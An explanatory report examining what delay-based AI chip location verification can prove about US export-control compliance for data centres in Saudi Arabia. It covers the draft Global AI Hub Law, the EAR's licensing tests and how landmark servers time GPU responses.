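# What chip location verification proves about export compliance in Saudi data centres under foreign law

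## Data centres on Saudi ground under another state's law

Chip location verification uses technical methods to check where an AI chip is. Most of the interest in it comes from export control. The United States restricts foreign sales of its most advanced AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Officials who have approved a shipment to one country want to know whether the chips are still there a year later. One way to check is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a computer at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response must have come from nearby.

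A proposed Saudi law complicates what a location check would mean for export compliance. Under the draft Global AI Hub Law, which the Saudi government put out for consultation in April 2025, a data centre on Saudi soil could operate under the law of a foreign country. Saudi Arabia would be the host state, and the foreign country, whose law would govern some or all of what happens inside, would be the guest state. A measurement could then prove that a chip is near Riyadh, in a hall run under a guest state's law, while the chip is still subject to US export rules. How much its location shows about compliance with those rules depends partly on how much authority the draft would give the guest state, which is less than the popular label "data embassy" suggests.

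### What the draft would allow

The Saudi regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), published the draft on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. CST (2025) said in its announcement that the draft was meant to attract investment in data centres and AI, and to make room for sovereign data centres that foreign governments and cloud companies could use. The draft deals with who may run computing facilities in the kingdom for foreigners, and whose law covers them. The law firm CMS observed in *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) that the term "AI" appears only in the draft's title, while the body refers to "advanced technologies".

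The basic unit of Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law is the hub. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), a hub is a whole data centre in Saudi Arabia or a "physically isolated and clearly demarcated section" of one. One building could therefore hold an ordinary Saudi server hall and two hubs under two different foreign laws, separated by interior walls. A building's location may not be enough to show which law applies to a server inside it.

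The draft law is not in force. CMS reported in spring 2026, in its country guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, that Saudi Arabia had not enacted it. The World Economic Forum also treated it as a draft in its May 2026 white paper, *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty*, and nothing reported by early December 2026 points to a change. If the government adopts the law, it will take effect sixty days after publication in the Official Gazette, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* (2025). The final wording may differ from the draft that lawyers commented on in 2025.

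The drafters provide for three kinds of hub, which differ in who runs the place and in how much of it foreign law covers.

| | Private Hub | Extended Hub | Virtual Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates it | The guest state | A private operator with Saudi approval | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia, with Saudi approval |
| Legal basis | Agreement between the two states | Agreement between the two states, and one with the operator | Saudi approval; a treaty is not necessarily required |
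| What foreign law covers | The hub as a whole | The operator's services | Customers' content |
| Whose courts | A matter for the agreement | A matter for the agreement | Those of the customer's home state |
| What Saudi Arabia keeps | Termination, emergency entry | The same, and authority over the operator outside the hub | Termination, and action against harmful hosting |

A Private Hub is the type of hub most like an embassy. A foreign government runs it for its own sole use, and its staff and property have legal protection against Saudi authorities. The Pinsent Masons article *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* quotes the wording as "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack". The "technology stack" presumably includes the servers and their chips, but the agreement between the two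 states would have to settle this, since it sets the limits of every immunity.

In an Extended Hub, a company replaces the government as operator, but lawyers' readings of the arrangement differ. Clyde & Co describes an operator hosting for itself or its own subscribers, which sounds like a commercial cloud region. O'Connell, a technology lawyer practising in the kingdom, describes in *KSA* (2025) hubs that host data for a guest state under an operator's management. The difference matters for export control because, on the first reading, anyone with a subscription could be using the chips. The extent of immunity is also uncertain. Al Tamimi & Company, in *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), reports that the provisions for Private Hubs carry over unless the parties agree otherwise. CMS found only a hint, in wording "not crystal clear", that the same privileges would be available. The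 guest state must ensure that its operators comply with the applicable law, and outside the hub an operator remains under Saudi law unless Saudi Arabia specifically exempts it.

Foreign law covers much less in a Virtual Hub. The provider is a Saudi company, and the foreign law applies to "customer content", which Pinsent Masons lists as the software, applications, data, text, audio, video or images that customers and their users store, transmit or process there. The list does not include racks or chips, so on a natural reading the hardware stays under Saudi law. The draft calls the state behind a Private or Extended Hub a "guest country" and the one behind a Virtual Hub a "designated foreign state", which Saudi Arabia approves for the purpose. The term "guest state" covers both.

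The foreign law that applies to a customer's content in a Virtual Hub must be that of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated. Clyde & Co writes of a foreign "state or states" approved for a hub, so the draft appears to permit more than one state's law in the same hub. Neighbouring servers could then hold content under different laws, and the law governing a server's content could change when a new customer rents it.

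Saudi Arabia also keeps the power to end any of these arrangements. The Council of Ministers could terminate an agreement or cancel an approval to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest state lapse. If a Virtual Hub were terminated, the law's provisions would continue to apply for 120 days, or longer if the notice so provides, so that customers can move their data out. Al Tamimi & Company reports that the agreement with the guest state sets this period for the other two kinds of arrangement. On the day after a Virtual Hub's 120-day notice expires, a location check on a chip that has not moved would return the same result as the day before, but the foreign legal regime would no longer apply to the chip.

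### Territory, jurisdiction and control

Talk of data embassies tends to run together three relations that a state or a company can have to a chip.

A state can agree not to use some of its powers over a particular building on its territory without giving up sovereignty over the land. A data hall near Riyadh therefore remains on Saudi territory, whatever it is called.

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, things and conduct. International lawyers divide it into the power to make rules, the power to adjudicate (to have courts decide cases under the rules) and the power to enforce (to search, seize, arrest or otherwise compel). States fairly often make rules for conduct abroad, especially when it involves their own nationals or goods, and their courts hear cases about it. Enforcement is tied much more closely to a state's own territory. A US court can fine a company for what it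 did with a chip in Riyadh and collect the fine from the company's assets in Texas, but US agents cannot enter the data centre and unplug the chip unless Saudi Arabia lets them.

Whoever has the keys to the data hall, the administrator passwords or access to the power switch has some control over the chips, whether or not they have a legal right to it.

Under the draft's arrangements for Virtual Hubs, legal authority over content, enforcement and control of the machines can belong to different parties. Pinsent Masons quotes the draft as placing customer content under the "exclusive jurisdiction, responsibility and liability" of the designated state's courts and public authorities. O'Connell explains that those courts could issue binding orders to produce, disclose or preserve content, and that Saudi authorities would cooperate in enforcing final orders. If a court in the customer's home state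 issues a final order to disclose a file, that state has made the rule and decided the case, and Saudi Arabia would help enforce the order. The service provider, which runs the machines, is the party that can produce the file.

Saudi Arabia has limited even the transfer of rule-making and adjudication by keeping a right to act under its own law or international law. It could use that right where it reasonably considers that hosting or processing some content might be a harmful act against the kingdom or another state, or interference in another state's internal affairs. Pinsent Masons also reports a general clause that nothing in the law is to prejudice Saudi safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. That clause leaves Saudi Arabia to judge, at least in the first instance, when those interests override the foreign regime.

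The word "exclusive" also has a limited reach because Saudi Arabia can by statute withdraw its own courts and officials from a dispute over data, but it cannot set aside a third country's law. US export rules attach to the chip itself, and US law determines whether they apply, regardless of any Saudi statute or treaty between Saudi Arabia and another guest state. The provisions these law firms describe cover data, services, premises and courts, but not export-controlled hardware.

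A location check bears on the first of the three relations. If a chip is within 100 kilometres of Riyadh, it is on Saudi territory, since no border runs that close to the city. Saudi Arabia therefore has the power to enforce there, except where it has agreed not to. The check does not show which foreign law governs a hall. Establishing that requires the floor plan and the agreement between the states, and in a Virtual Hub it requires knowing where the customer is domiciled, which a chip's position in the building does not show.

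### Embassies and the Luxembourg precedent

Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, missions enjoy immunity because they need it to do their work, not because their premises are foreign territory. One could still object that a hub with enough immunity stops being Saudi territory in any useful sense, and many people believe something similar about embassies. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, traces that belief to early jurists such as Grotius, who treated ambassadors as if they were outside the host state. On that view, the embassy was a kind of floating territory of the country that sent it.

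In *Fatemi v. United States*, a US court held in 1963 that an embassy is not the territory of the sending state. It added that local police have authority to enter when someone breaks local law there and the mission does not invoke its inviolability. That second holding would be hard to understand if the embassy were foreign territory, since police need more than a lack of objection to enter another country.

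An embassy has very strong protection against entry. The juridical committee of the Organization of American States concluded that the inviolability of a mission's premises under Article 22 of the Vienna Convention has no exceptions. It noted in the same document that people with diplomatic privileges must still respect the receiving state's laws. The host state therefore gives up enforcement jurisdiction inside the building, but its laws still apply there.

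The first data embassy followed this pattern. A data embassy is a facility in one country that holds another country's data under special legal protection. Estonia, which runs much of its government online and came under large-scale cyberattack in 2007, signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of its state data and systems there. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, described the deal to Euronews (2019) in sweeping terms: "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

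Luxembourg's government stated, in the explanatory memorandum it sent to parliament with the treaty, that the data centre is not an embassy in either law or diplomacy and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi No 7185*, 2017, which includes the full agreement). The parliamentary committee that examined the bill wrote in its report that the centre lies on the territory of the Grand Duchy (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi 7185*, 2023). Article 4 of the agreement is consistent with this, since it obliges Luxembourg to protect the premises against intrusion or damage "within the territory of Luxembourg".

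The phrase "our jurisdiction" is only partly accurate. Under Article 3, Estonia's premises in Luxembourg are exempt from search, requisition, attachment and execution, and no Luxembourg official may enter without the approval of Estonia's representative. The parties presume approval in a fire or similar emergency, so this protection is weaker than a true embassy's. Article 5 gives Estonia's equipment immunity from every form of legal process, and Article 6 treats the stored data as Estonian state archives. These provisions limit what Luxembourg's authorities can do, but none provides that Estonian law governs the premises. Article 8 places the agreement under international and European Union law, supplemented by Luxembourg's own laws where they apply. The committee explained that this allows Luxembourg's tax rules to operate without the treaty having to list them.

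The Saudi draft goes further than its precedent, the Luxembourg treaty, because it would apply a guest state's law to services or content, while the treaty mostly restrains the host. The World Economic Forum distinguishes two legal routes to such an arrangement. One is a treaty between two states, such as those Luxembourg made with Estonia in 2017 and Monaco in 2021. The other is a statute of the host, such as Bahrain's, which allowed foreign law to apply to designated cloud environments. The Saudi draft combines the two, with treaties for Private and Extended Hubs and an approval procedure for Virtual Hubs. On either route, the host creates the regime by exercising its own sovereignty over the place, which is a good reason to think that the territory remains its own.

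The precedent is less helpful on the chips themselves. Estonia owns the equipment in Luxembourg, and Article 5 gives it immunity as Estonian state property. The centre stores government records and, according to the committee, is not connected to the internet. A large Extended Hub might hold processors that belong to a private company and serve paying subscribers over the network. Nothing in the Luxembourg agreement shows that a host would grant such property immunity from legal process, and the uncertain wording that CMS found in the Saudi draft leaves the question open. The Saudi arrangement could also end sooner, since a Virtual Hub might have only the 120 days, while either party to the Luxembourg agreement may leave it on 24 months' notice.

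### An invented example: two halls near Riyadh

This hypothetical case assumes that Saudi Arabia has enacted the draft in its 2025 form. A data centre near Riyadh has two adjoining halls. The first, Hub A, is an Extended Hub under the law of guest state G. The second, Hub B, is a Virtual Hub whose customers all come from state H, so H's law covers their content. Neither G nor H is the United States.

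The United States has granted an authorisation for Hub A. Authorisation here means any licence, licence exception or validated status under which someone may lawfully export and hold a controlled chip. The authorisation for Hub A covers 1,152 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used for most AI computing) in 16 racks of 72. It names the operator of Hub A as their end user and does not extend to Hub B.

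| | Hub A | Hub B |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia |
| Guest state | G | H |
| In charge of the machines | The operator | A Saudi service provider |
| What the guest state's law covers | The operator's services | Customers' content |
| US authorisation for the 1,152 GPUs | Yes | No |

Saudi Arabia is sovereign over the site of Hub A, has approved its operator and can terminate the hub. State G's law governs the service that the operator provides with a GPU in the hub's ninth rack, and US law sets the conditions on which the operator may have that GPU. If technicians moved the rack through the connecting door into Hub B, the GPU would move perhaps thirty metres and still be "near Riyadh", but State H's law would replace State G's. Saudi and US law would still apply.

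The three legal orders can also conflict when the GPUs have not moved and nobody disputes where they are. BIS might, for example, ask the operator of Hub A for records of who used the GPUs in March. US law may require the operator to answer as a condition of the authorisation, while G's data protection law may forbid it to hand over subscribers' names. Saudi Arabia could in principle send officers to collect the records, but it may have promised G in the bilateral agreement not to enter for that purpose.

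## What US export rules attach to a chip in Saudi Arabia

BIS has authority over the operator of Hub A because the GPUs in its racks are still subject to the EAR, whoever owns them and whatever law G applies in the building. A chip subject to the EAR may or may not need a licence, depending on where it is going, who will have it and what they will use it for.

### Why US jurisdiction follows the chip

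The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734 of the EAR) lists what the rules cover, including everything inside the United States and "all U.S. origin items wherever located". The text sets no time limit and makes no exception for an item that a foreign buyer has paid for, installed or resold. A US-origin GPU in its fourth year near Riyadh is therefore still subject to the EAR.

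Many of Nvidia's data-centre chips are made in Taiwan, but US export rules can still cover them through the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. This rule brings a foreign-made chip under the EAR if the chip meets the technical criteria on the US control list and comes from a plant that is itself the product of certain US technology or software. In practice, that includes the leading factories, which depend on US equipment. The rule also requires "knowledge" that the chip is going to "any location worldwide", a condition that almost any export meets. BIS rewrote much of the surrounding regime in November 2026 but kept this worldwide scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A server built abroad can also come under the EAR because of its US parts. For a country such as Saudi Arabia, this generally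 happens once controlled US content exceeds 25 per cent of the server's value.

"Subject to the EAR" means only that BIS has the authority to set requirements for an item. Other parts of the regulations contain those requirements, and not all of these items need a licence. An ordinary office laptop of US origin, for example, is subject to the EAR but can usually go to Riyadh without one.

A chip remains subject to US export rules after it is resold, but resale can change who is liable for a violation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes US government guidance that "the law follows the goods". According to the paper, Nvidia and the companies that build servers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells the chips, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Warning signs in a transaction create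 a duty to inquire, and an exporter cannot protect itself by avoiding the information. The foreign reseller is also liable. BIS can impose a civil penalty on it unilaterally, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to seek an indictment and then extradition.

Part 734 directs BIS officials working abroad to act with due care and, as far as possible, consistently with the host country's laws. They might need permission from both Saudi Arabia and G to inspect Hub A.

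### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

The EAR control three kinds of event. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

If the operator of Hub A ships a rack to a sister site in Bahrain, it makes a reexport. If it sells the rack to a company in Jeddah, it makes an in-country transfer even if the buyer leaves the rack where it is, because the definition of an in-country transfer does not require the item to move. The definition does not mention ownership either, so a sale and leaseback that leaves the same company using the GPUs for the same purpose would not obviously fall within it.

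For technology and source code, the definitions also cover disclosure to a person. If an engineer from G reads controlled design documents while working in Hub A, the EAR generally treats that as a reexport to G, the engineer's country of citizenship or permanent residence, though there are exemptions. The ordinary definitions have no equivalent for chips, so the same engineer can replace a GPU in the ninth rack without US law treating the GPU as reexported to G.

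### What decides whether a chip needs authorisation

The exporter first classifies the item. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, and computers containing them fall under 4A090. Related entries cover products with the same computing power that belong elsewhere on the list, such as some encryption equipment. Most cases then depend on four facts.

| Test | What decides it | For Hub A |
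|---|---|---|
| Destination | The country the chip is going to | Saudi Arabia, unless hub status changes this |
| Headquarters | Where the recipient and its ultimate parent have their head offices | Depends on who owns the operator |
| End user | Who receives and uses the chip | The operator named in the authorisation |
| End use | What the computing is for, and for whom | Depends partly on the operator's subscribers |

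BIS sorts destinations into country groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Macau is listed separately, but the rules on advanced chips usually treat it the same way. Saudi Arabia has long been in Group D:4, which contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the headquarters test because a Chinese company can own a subsidiary anywhere. The test was part of the October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any entity with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. On 31 May 2026, after exporters had begun to doubt that the requirement still applied, BIS confirmed that it did. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements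 for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026) explains that it applies in every destination outside the United States. Supplying these chips to a Riyadh company therefore requires a licence if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen.

Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points out that the BIS guidance did not settle whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent", a question exporters had asked since 2023. A joint venture owned half by a Saudi fund and half by a Chinese firm would be hard to classify. BIS also allowed "bona fide operators of data centers" to continue using, until further notice, chips they already had, but did not define "bona fide".

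Under the end-user test, organisations on the Entity List, which BIS maintains, cannot receive specified items without a licence. In September 2025 BIS extended such restrictions to certain affiliates of listed organisations, then suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Whether a Saudi buyer with a listed shareholder needs a licence may therefore depend on what BIS did when the suspension expired. An authorisation can also name its own end user, as the one for Hub A does, and a company it does not cover is the wrong recipient even if that company is on no list.

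In 2026, the law changed most on end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over the cloud is not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent time on a chip abroad that it could not have bought. BIS's interim final rule of 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. Commercial recommender systems, such as those run by online shops and social networks, are exempt.

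BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 chip has a rating of roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. If the 1,152 GPUs in Hub A were H100s, the operator would reach the threshold by giving such customers about two-thirds of them. With Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, less than a third would be enough.

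The control also covers changes after delivery. Morrison Foerster explains that a licence becomes necessary if a data centre switches from a permitted use to serving these customers above the threshold, even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving them above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Hub A and Hub B have different operators and fall under different foreign laws, but they share a building. If they also shared a network and a pool of jobs, their totals might be combined despite the interior wall between them.

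### The rule for Saudi Arabia in late 2026

Before 2025, the US required a licence to send the most advanced chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Saudi Arabia. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which replaced this with a worldwide licence requirement, with exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes one that allowed chips to go to 18 allies and partners, which did not include Saudi Arabia.

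The rule's main compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Companies never had to meet it, because BIS announced that month, under the Trump administration, that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, and exporters had to work out which older requirements within it still applied.

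US export controls still applied to Saudi chip purchases after the May 2025 announcement. Six months later, the Commerce Department was still authorising those purchases company by company, and the May 2026 guidance still treats destinations that needed a licence before the Diffusion Rule as a relevant category. Some reporting at the time overstated the change, including Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*, from May 2025, which said the United States had "scrapped export controls on its most advanced AI chips".

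The November 2026 rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement. Morrison Foerster reports that it restores the earlier licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Unless BIS has removed Saudi Arabia from D:4, exporters again need a licence or another authorisation to send these chips there, based on the destination alone. The tests for headquarters, end user and end use also apply. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

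Licence requirements depend heavily on how BIS treats each country. The same rule added requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a high risk of diversion, but excluded companies with a US headquarters or parent, subject to reporting. By its terms, that exclusion does not cover Saudi Arabia. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Commerce Department gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment in July 2026, letting its government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The approved companies include the Emirati firm G42 and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI.

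### Conditions on approved Saudi sales

The best-known Saudi authorisation is for Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. In November 2025 the US government authorised Humain and G42 each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 Blackwell chips. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025) wrote in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was "engaging" with the companies about these requirements and would monitor compliance.

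The announcement gave the quantity but little else, omitting how often Humain must report, whether it must list serial numbers, and which customers it may serve. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) raised the idea of publishing the requirements as part of a clearer roadmap for exports to the Gulf. There may be good reasons to keep security arrangements confidential, but without knowing what Humain had promised, an outsider who knew the location of every Humain GPU still could not check whether the company was complying.

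The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been more open about certain exports to China, for which it published its conditions in January 2026. The recipient must screen its customers rigorously enough to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or whose ultimate parent companies have their headquarters there. Humain may have agreed to similar terms, but the conditions for China are not evidence that it did.

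In May 2025 Nvidia described an initial sale of 18,000 chips to the Saudi side, with several hundred thousand to follow over five years. In October 2026 Humain added another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing, 50 of them for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A rack of 72 GB300s draws about 135 kilowatts, so the 35,000 chips allowed in 2025 would use about 65 megawatts before cooling. If the new capacity uses similar chips, that allowance would probably not cover it, even with nothing else installed. The US customer may also hold its own authorisation, so neighbouring racks in one Humain building could have different end users and different conditions.

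### The Data Center Validated End User scheme

A company that expects to buy chips repeatedly can seek validated end user status instead of applying for a licence each time. A validated end user is a foreign recipient that BIS has vetted in advance, so that US exporters can ship specified items to it under a general authorisation. BIS extended this status to data centres from 2 October 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that a data centre must first meet strict requirements, including physical security and cybersecurity, and exporters can then ship to it without individual licence applications.

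Avellar and Grunewald report that Data Center Validated End Users must keep inventory logs and submit reports twice a year. An ordinary licence might not impose these duties. The general record-keeping rules in the EAR do not require inventory logs. The export filings that BIS holds show cumulative shipments rather than what is in a building today, so an inventory log would be much more useful to an inspector checking a list of serial numbers.

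In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule split the validated end user scheme in two. One branch, for "universal" validated end users, let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centres around the world under a single authorisation. BIS has rescinded most of the rule, which presumably ends the universal branch, but the original 2024 scheme does not depend on that rule.

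The data centre's host country must also assure the United States that the technology will be "safe and secure", as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported when the scheme began. For an ordinary Saudi data centre, Saudi Arabia gives the assurance and can enforce it through its police and courts. For Hub A, Saudi Arabia may have promised G that Saudi officials will stay out except in an emergency. It could still give the assurance, but it would have fewer ways to keep it. BIS might reasonably want a second assurance from G, whose law governs the operator's services, although G has no police in Riyadh to enforce it.

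### Whether a hub is a separate destination

If a chip in Hub A counted as being in G rather than in Saudi Arabia, the country test would have a different result. For example, if G were a close US ally to which exporters can send advanced chips without a licence, chips for a hall with hub status would not need a licence, but chips for a neighbouring hall ten metres away still would.

A hub governed by foreign law is arguably still a Saudi destination, because the licence requirement depends on the country to which the chip is going and the hub remains on Saudi territory. The EAR's definitions support this reading. They refer to shipment "from one foreign country to another" and to changes "within the same foreign country", and do not mention the law that governs a building. The EAR treats special zones in the United States similarly. A US foreign trade zone has its own customs regime, but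 part 734 still counts goods inside it as being in the United States.

The weak point is the word "country", because BIS does not simply follow sovereignty for export purposes. Macau is part of China but has its own place in the rules, as Hong Kong did until BIS folded it into China in 2020. A territory with a separate legal system can evidently be a separate destination. But Macau and Hong Kong got that status from BIS, which lists destinations by name, and BIS removed Hong Kong's without any change in its location. BIS could in principle create an entry for Saudi hubs, but a Saudi statute or a treaty between Saudi Arabia and G could not.

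If a hub counted as part of the country whose law applied there, a chip sent from California to a US-law hub near Riyadh would never leave the United States, and there would be no export to license. Nothing in part 734 supports this reading. When BIS wanted to ease the rules for US companies in Malaysia or Brazil, it wrote an exclusion based on where they are headquartered.

In 2025, Computer Weekly reported that political analysts and industry insiders thought the Global AI Hub Law would let Saudi Arabia obtain chips that US rules then barred it from having. It described hubs as having embassy status, with operators answerable only to the laws of their home nations, which is more than the draft offers. The report did not explain how the chips would become lawful. If the idea was that the hub law would change the chips' destination, it was wrong for the reasons above. A more plausible version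 is that foreign cloud companies, especially American ones, would get authorisation more easily than a Saudi buyer, and that the hub law would persuade them to build in the kingdom. The universal branch of the validated end user scheme, which existed at the time, would have suited that plan well. The hub law would then affect who applies, and perhaps how favourably BIS views the application, but the destination would still be Saudi Arabia.

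The embassy comparison has a stronger legal basis than the reporting suggests. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on weapons, treat the transfer of a defence article to a foreign embassy in the United States as an export, even if the article never leaves US soil. The EAR have a similar but narrower provision, which treats handing controlled encryption software in the United States to "an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country" as an export. By analogy, a chip that passes to state G's own Private Hub near Riyadh would count as going to G.

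The text of the EAR does not support the analogy. Its embassy provision covers encryption software, and the general definition of an export, which applies to chips, has no such provision. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) wrote the current definitions partly to make them consistent with those in the ITAR, which already contained the embassy provision, and did not carry it over for goods in general.

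Even if BIS had carried the provision over, it would not support the argument. The provision adds a handover in Washington to the list of exports, since nothing is shipped abroad and the handover would otherwise escape control, but it removes nothing from that list. A GPU sent from the United States to a Private Hub has already been exported to Saudi Arabia in the ordinary way by the time G's staff sign for it. Both embassy rules concern who receives an item, which the EAR already cover for chips through the end-user test. If the operator of Hub A handed its GPUs to G's government, the end user would change within Saudi Arabia, and the operator would need an authorisation that covered the transfer.

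The better reading is therefore that the destination of a chip in Hub A is Saudi Arabia, and that only BIS can change that. A published BIS opinion on hubs would settle the question, but there is little reason to expect one while the Saudi law is still a draft.

### What state G's export law adds

G's own export controls may apply to the same GPUs. Under Part 734, complying with either the EAR or foreign law does not excuse anyone from complying with the other. A permit from G to install, use or move a GPU therefore cannot replace a missing US authorisation.

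How much G's law adds depends on how G wrote it. Export statutes commonly control goods as they leave a state's customs territory. The GPUs for Hub A might travel from Taiwan to Riyadh without entering G, and a statute of that type would then hardly apply to them. G might still regulate the operator as one of its companies, or control technical help that its nationals give abroad. It could also write the hub into its statute and require a permit before anyone takes a chip out of the hall. Saudi Arabia would have to accept that in the bilateral agreement, and the operator would then need two permissions to move a rack, one of them still under US law.

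G affects the US analysis more through ownership than through its laws. If G were a D:5 country and the operator had its headquarters there, the headquarters test would require a US licence for every advanced chip in the hall. It would require the same licences if Hub A were an ordinary Saudi data centre with no guest state.

G's law could conflict with US law over which customers the operator of Hub A may serve, as well as over subscribers' records. Some states have blocking statutes, which prohibit their companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions or export rules. If G had one that covered the EAR, the operator could break G's law by refusing a customer and US law by accepting the same customer. Its choice might depend on whether it feared a fine in G more than losing its supply of chips.

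## What a delay measurement proves about distance

A location check gives direct evidence about only one of the four facts that decide most licensing cases, the destination. Delay-based verification can test the claim that Hub A's GPUs are near Riyadh by converting each GPU's response time into a maximum distance.

GPS is hard to rely on for verifying where a chip is, because its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, mentions a working attack that cost researchers about $200. A device using GPS also calculates and reports its own position, so whoever controls the device may be able to change what it reports. In a delay measurement, a computer that the verifier trusts does the timing.

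### How a landmark server times a chip

That trusted computer is called a landmark server, and its owner knows exactly where it is. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the basic exchange between landmark and chip. A plan for putting IAPS's proposal into practice, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds the working details. Put together, the steps are:

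1. The machine containing the chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark, and the chip identifies itself with a key stored inside it.
2. The landmark notes the time and sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The landmark notes the time again and checks the signature. The difference between the two times is the round-trip time.
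5. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically about 20 times, and keeps the shortest result.
6. Other landmarks do the same, and software combines their results into a region where the chip must be, or probably is.

The challenge has to be new each time because a chip that could predict it might send the answer early and seem closer than it is. The landmark uses only its own clock, so changing the chip's clock can't distort the result.

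Keeping the shortest of 20 results makes sense because network problems almost always add delay. A busy router can delay a message but cannot make it arrive before light would. Each reply therefore sets a valid upper limit on the distance, and the fastest reply sets the tightest one. Timing all 1,152 GPUs in Hub A from five landmarks, 20 times each, would take about 115,000 short exchanges, which is very little traffic for a data centre.

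Most GPUs cannot run this protocol alone, so an ordinary processor in the same server handles the connection. If that processor could produce the answers itself, the landmark would measure the distance to the processor, and the GPU could be somewhere else. Under the implementation plan, the processor may therefore only pass on messages that the GPU has signed.

The chip could also start the exchange. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that times a landmark's replies, works out its own location and discloses only that it is in an allowed area. State G might prefer this for Hub A because nobody outside the hall would receive even an approximate position. But the verifier would then have to trust the chip's timing as well as its key.

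### From a time to a distance

Let T be the round-trip time, p the shortest time in which the chip could possibly process the challenge, d the straight-line distance between landmark and chip, and v the fastest speed at which a signal could travel. The signal has to cover at least the distance d twice, which takes at least 2d/v. Processing takes at least p. So

T ≥ 2d/v + p

and rearranging gives

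d ≤ v(T − p)/2.

The formula gives a maximum distance. A cable detour or a busy router raises both T and the maximum, but the chip is still within that distance. The result is the same if the outward trip is slower than the return, because the formula uses only the total time.

A mistake in p can make the limit wrong. If the verifier sets p at 0.5 milliseconds but someone finds a way to make the chip answer in 0.1, the verifier subtracts 0.4 milliseconds too much, and the circle's radius is 40 to 60 km too small. Setting p to zero avoids this risk but makes the circle larger.

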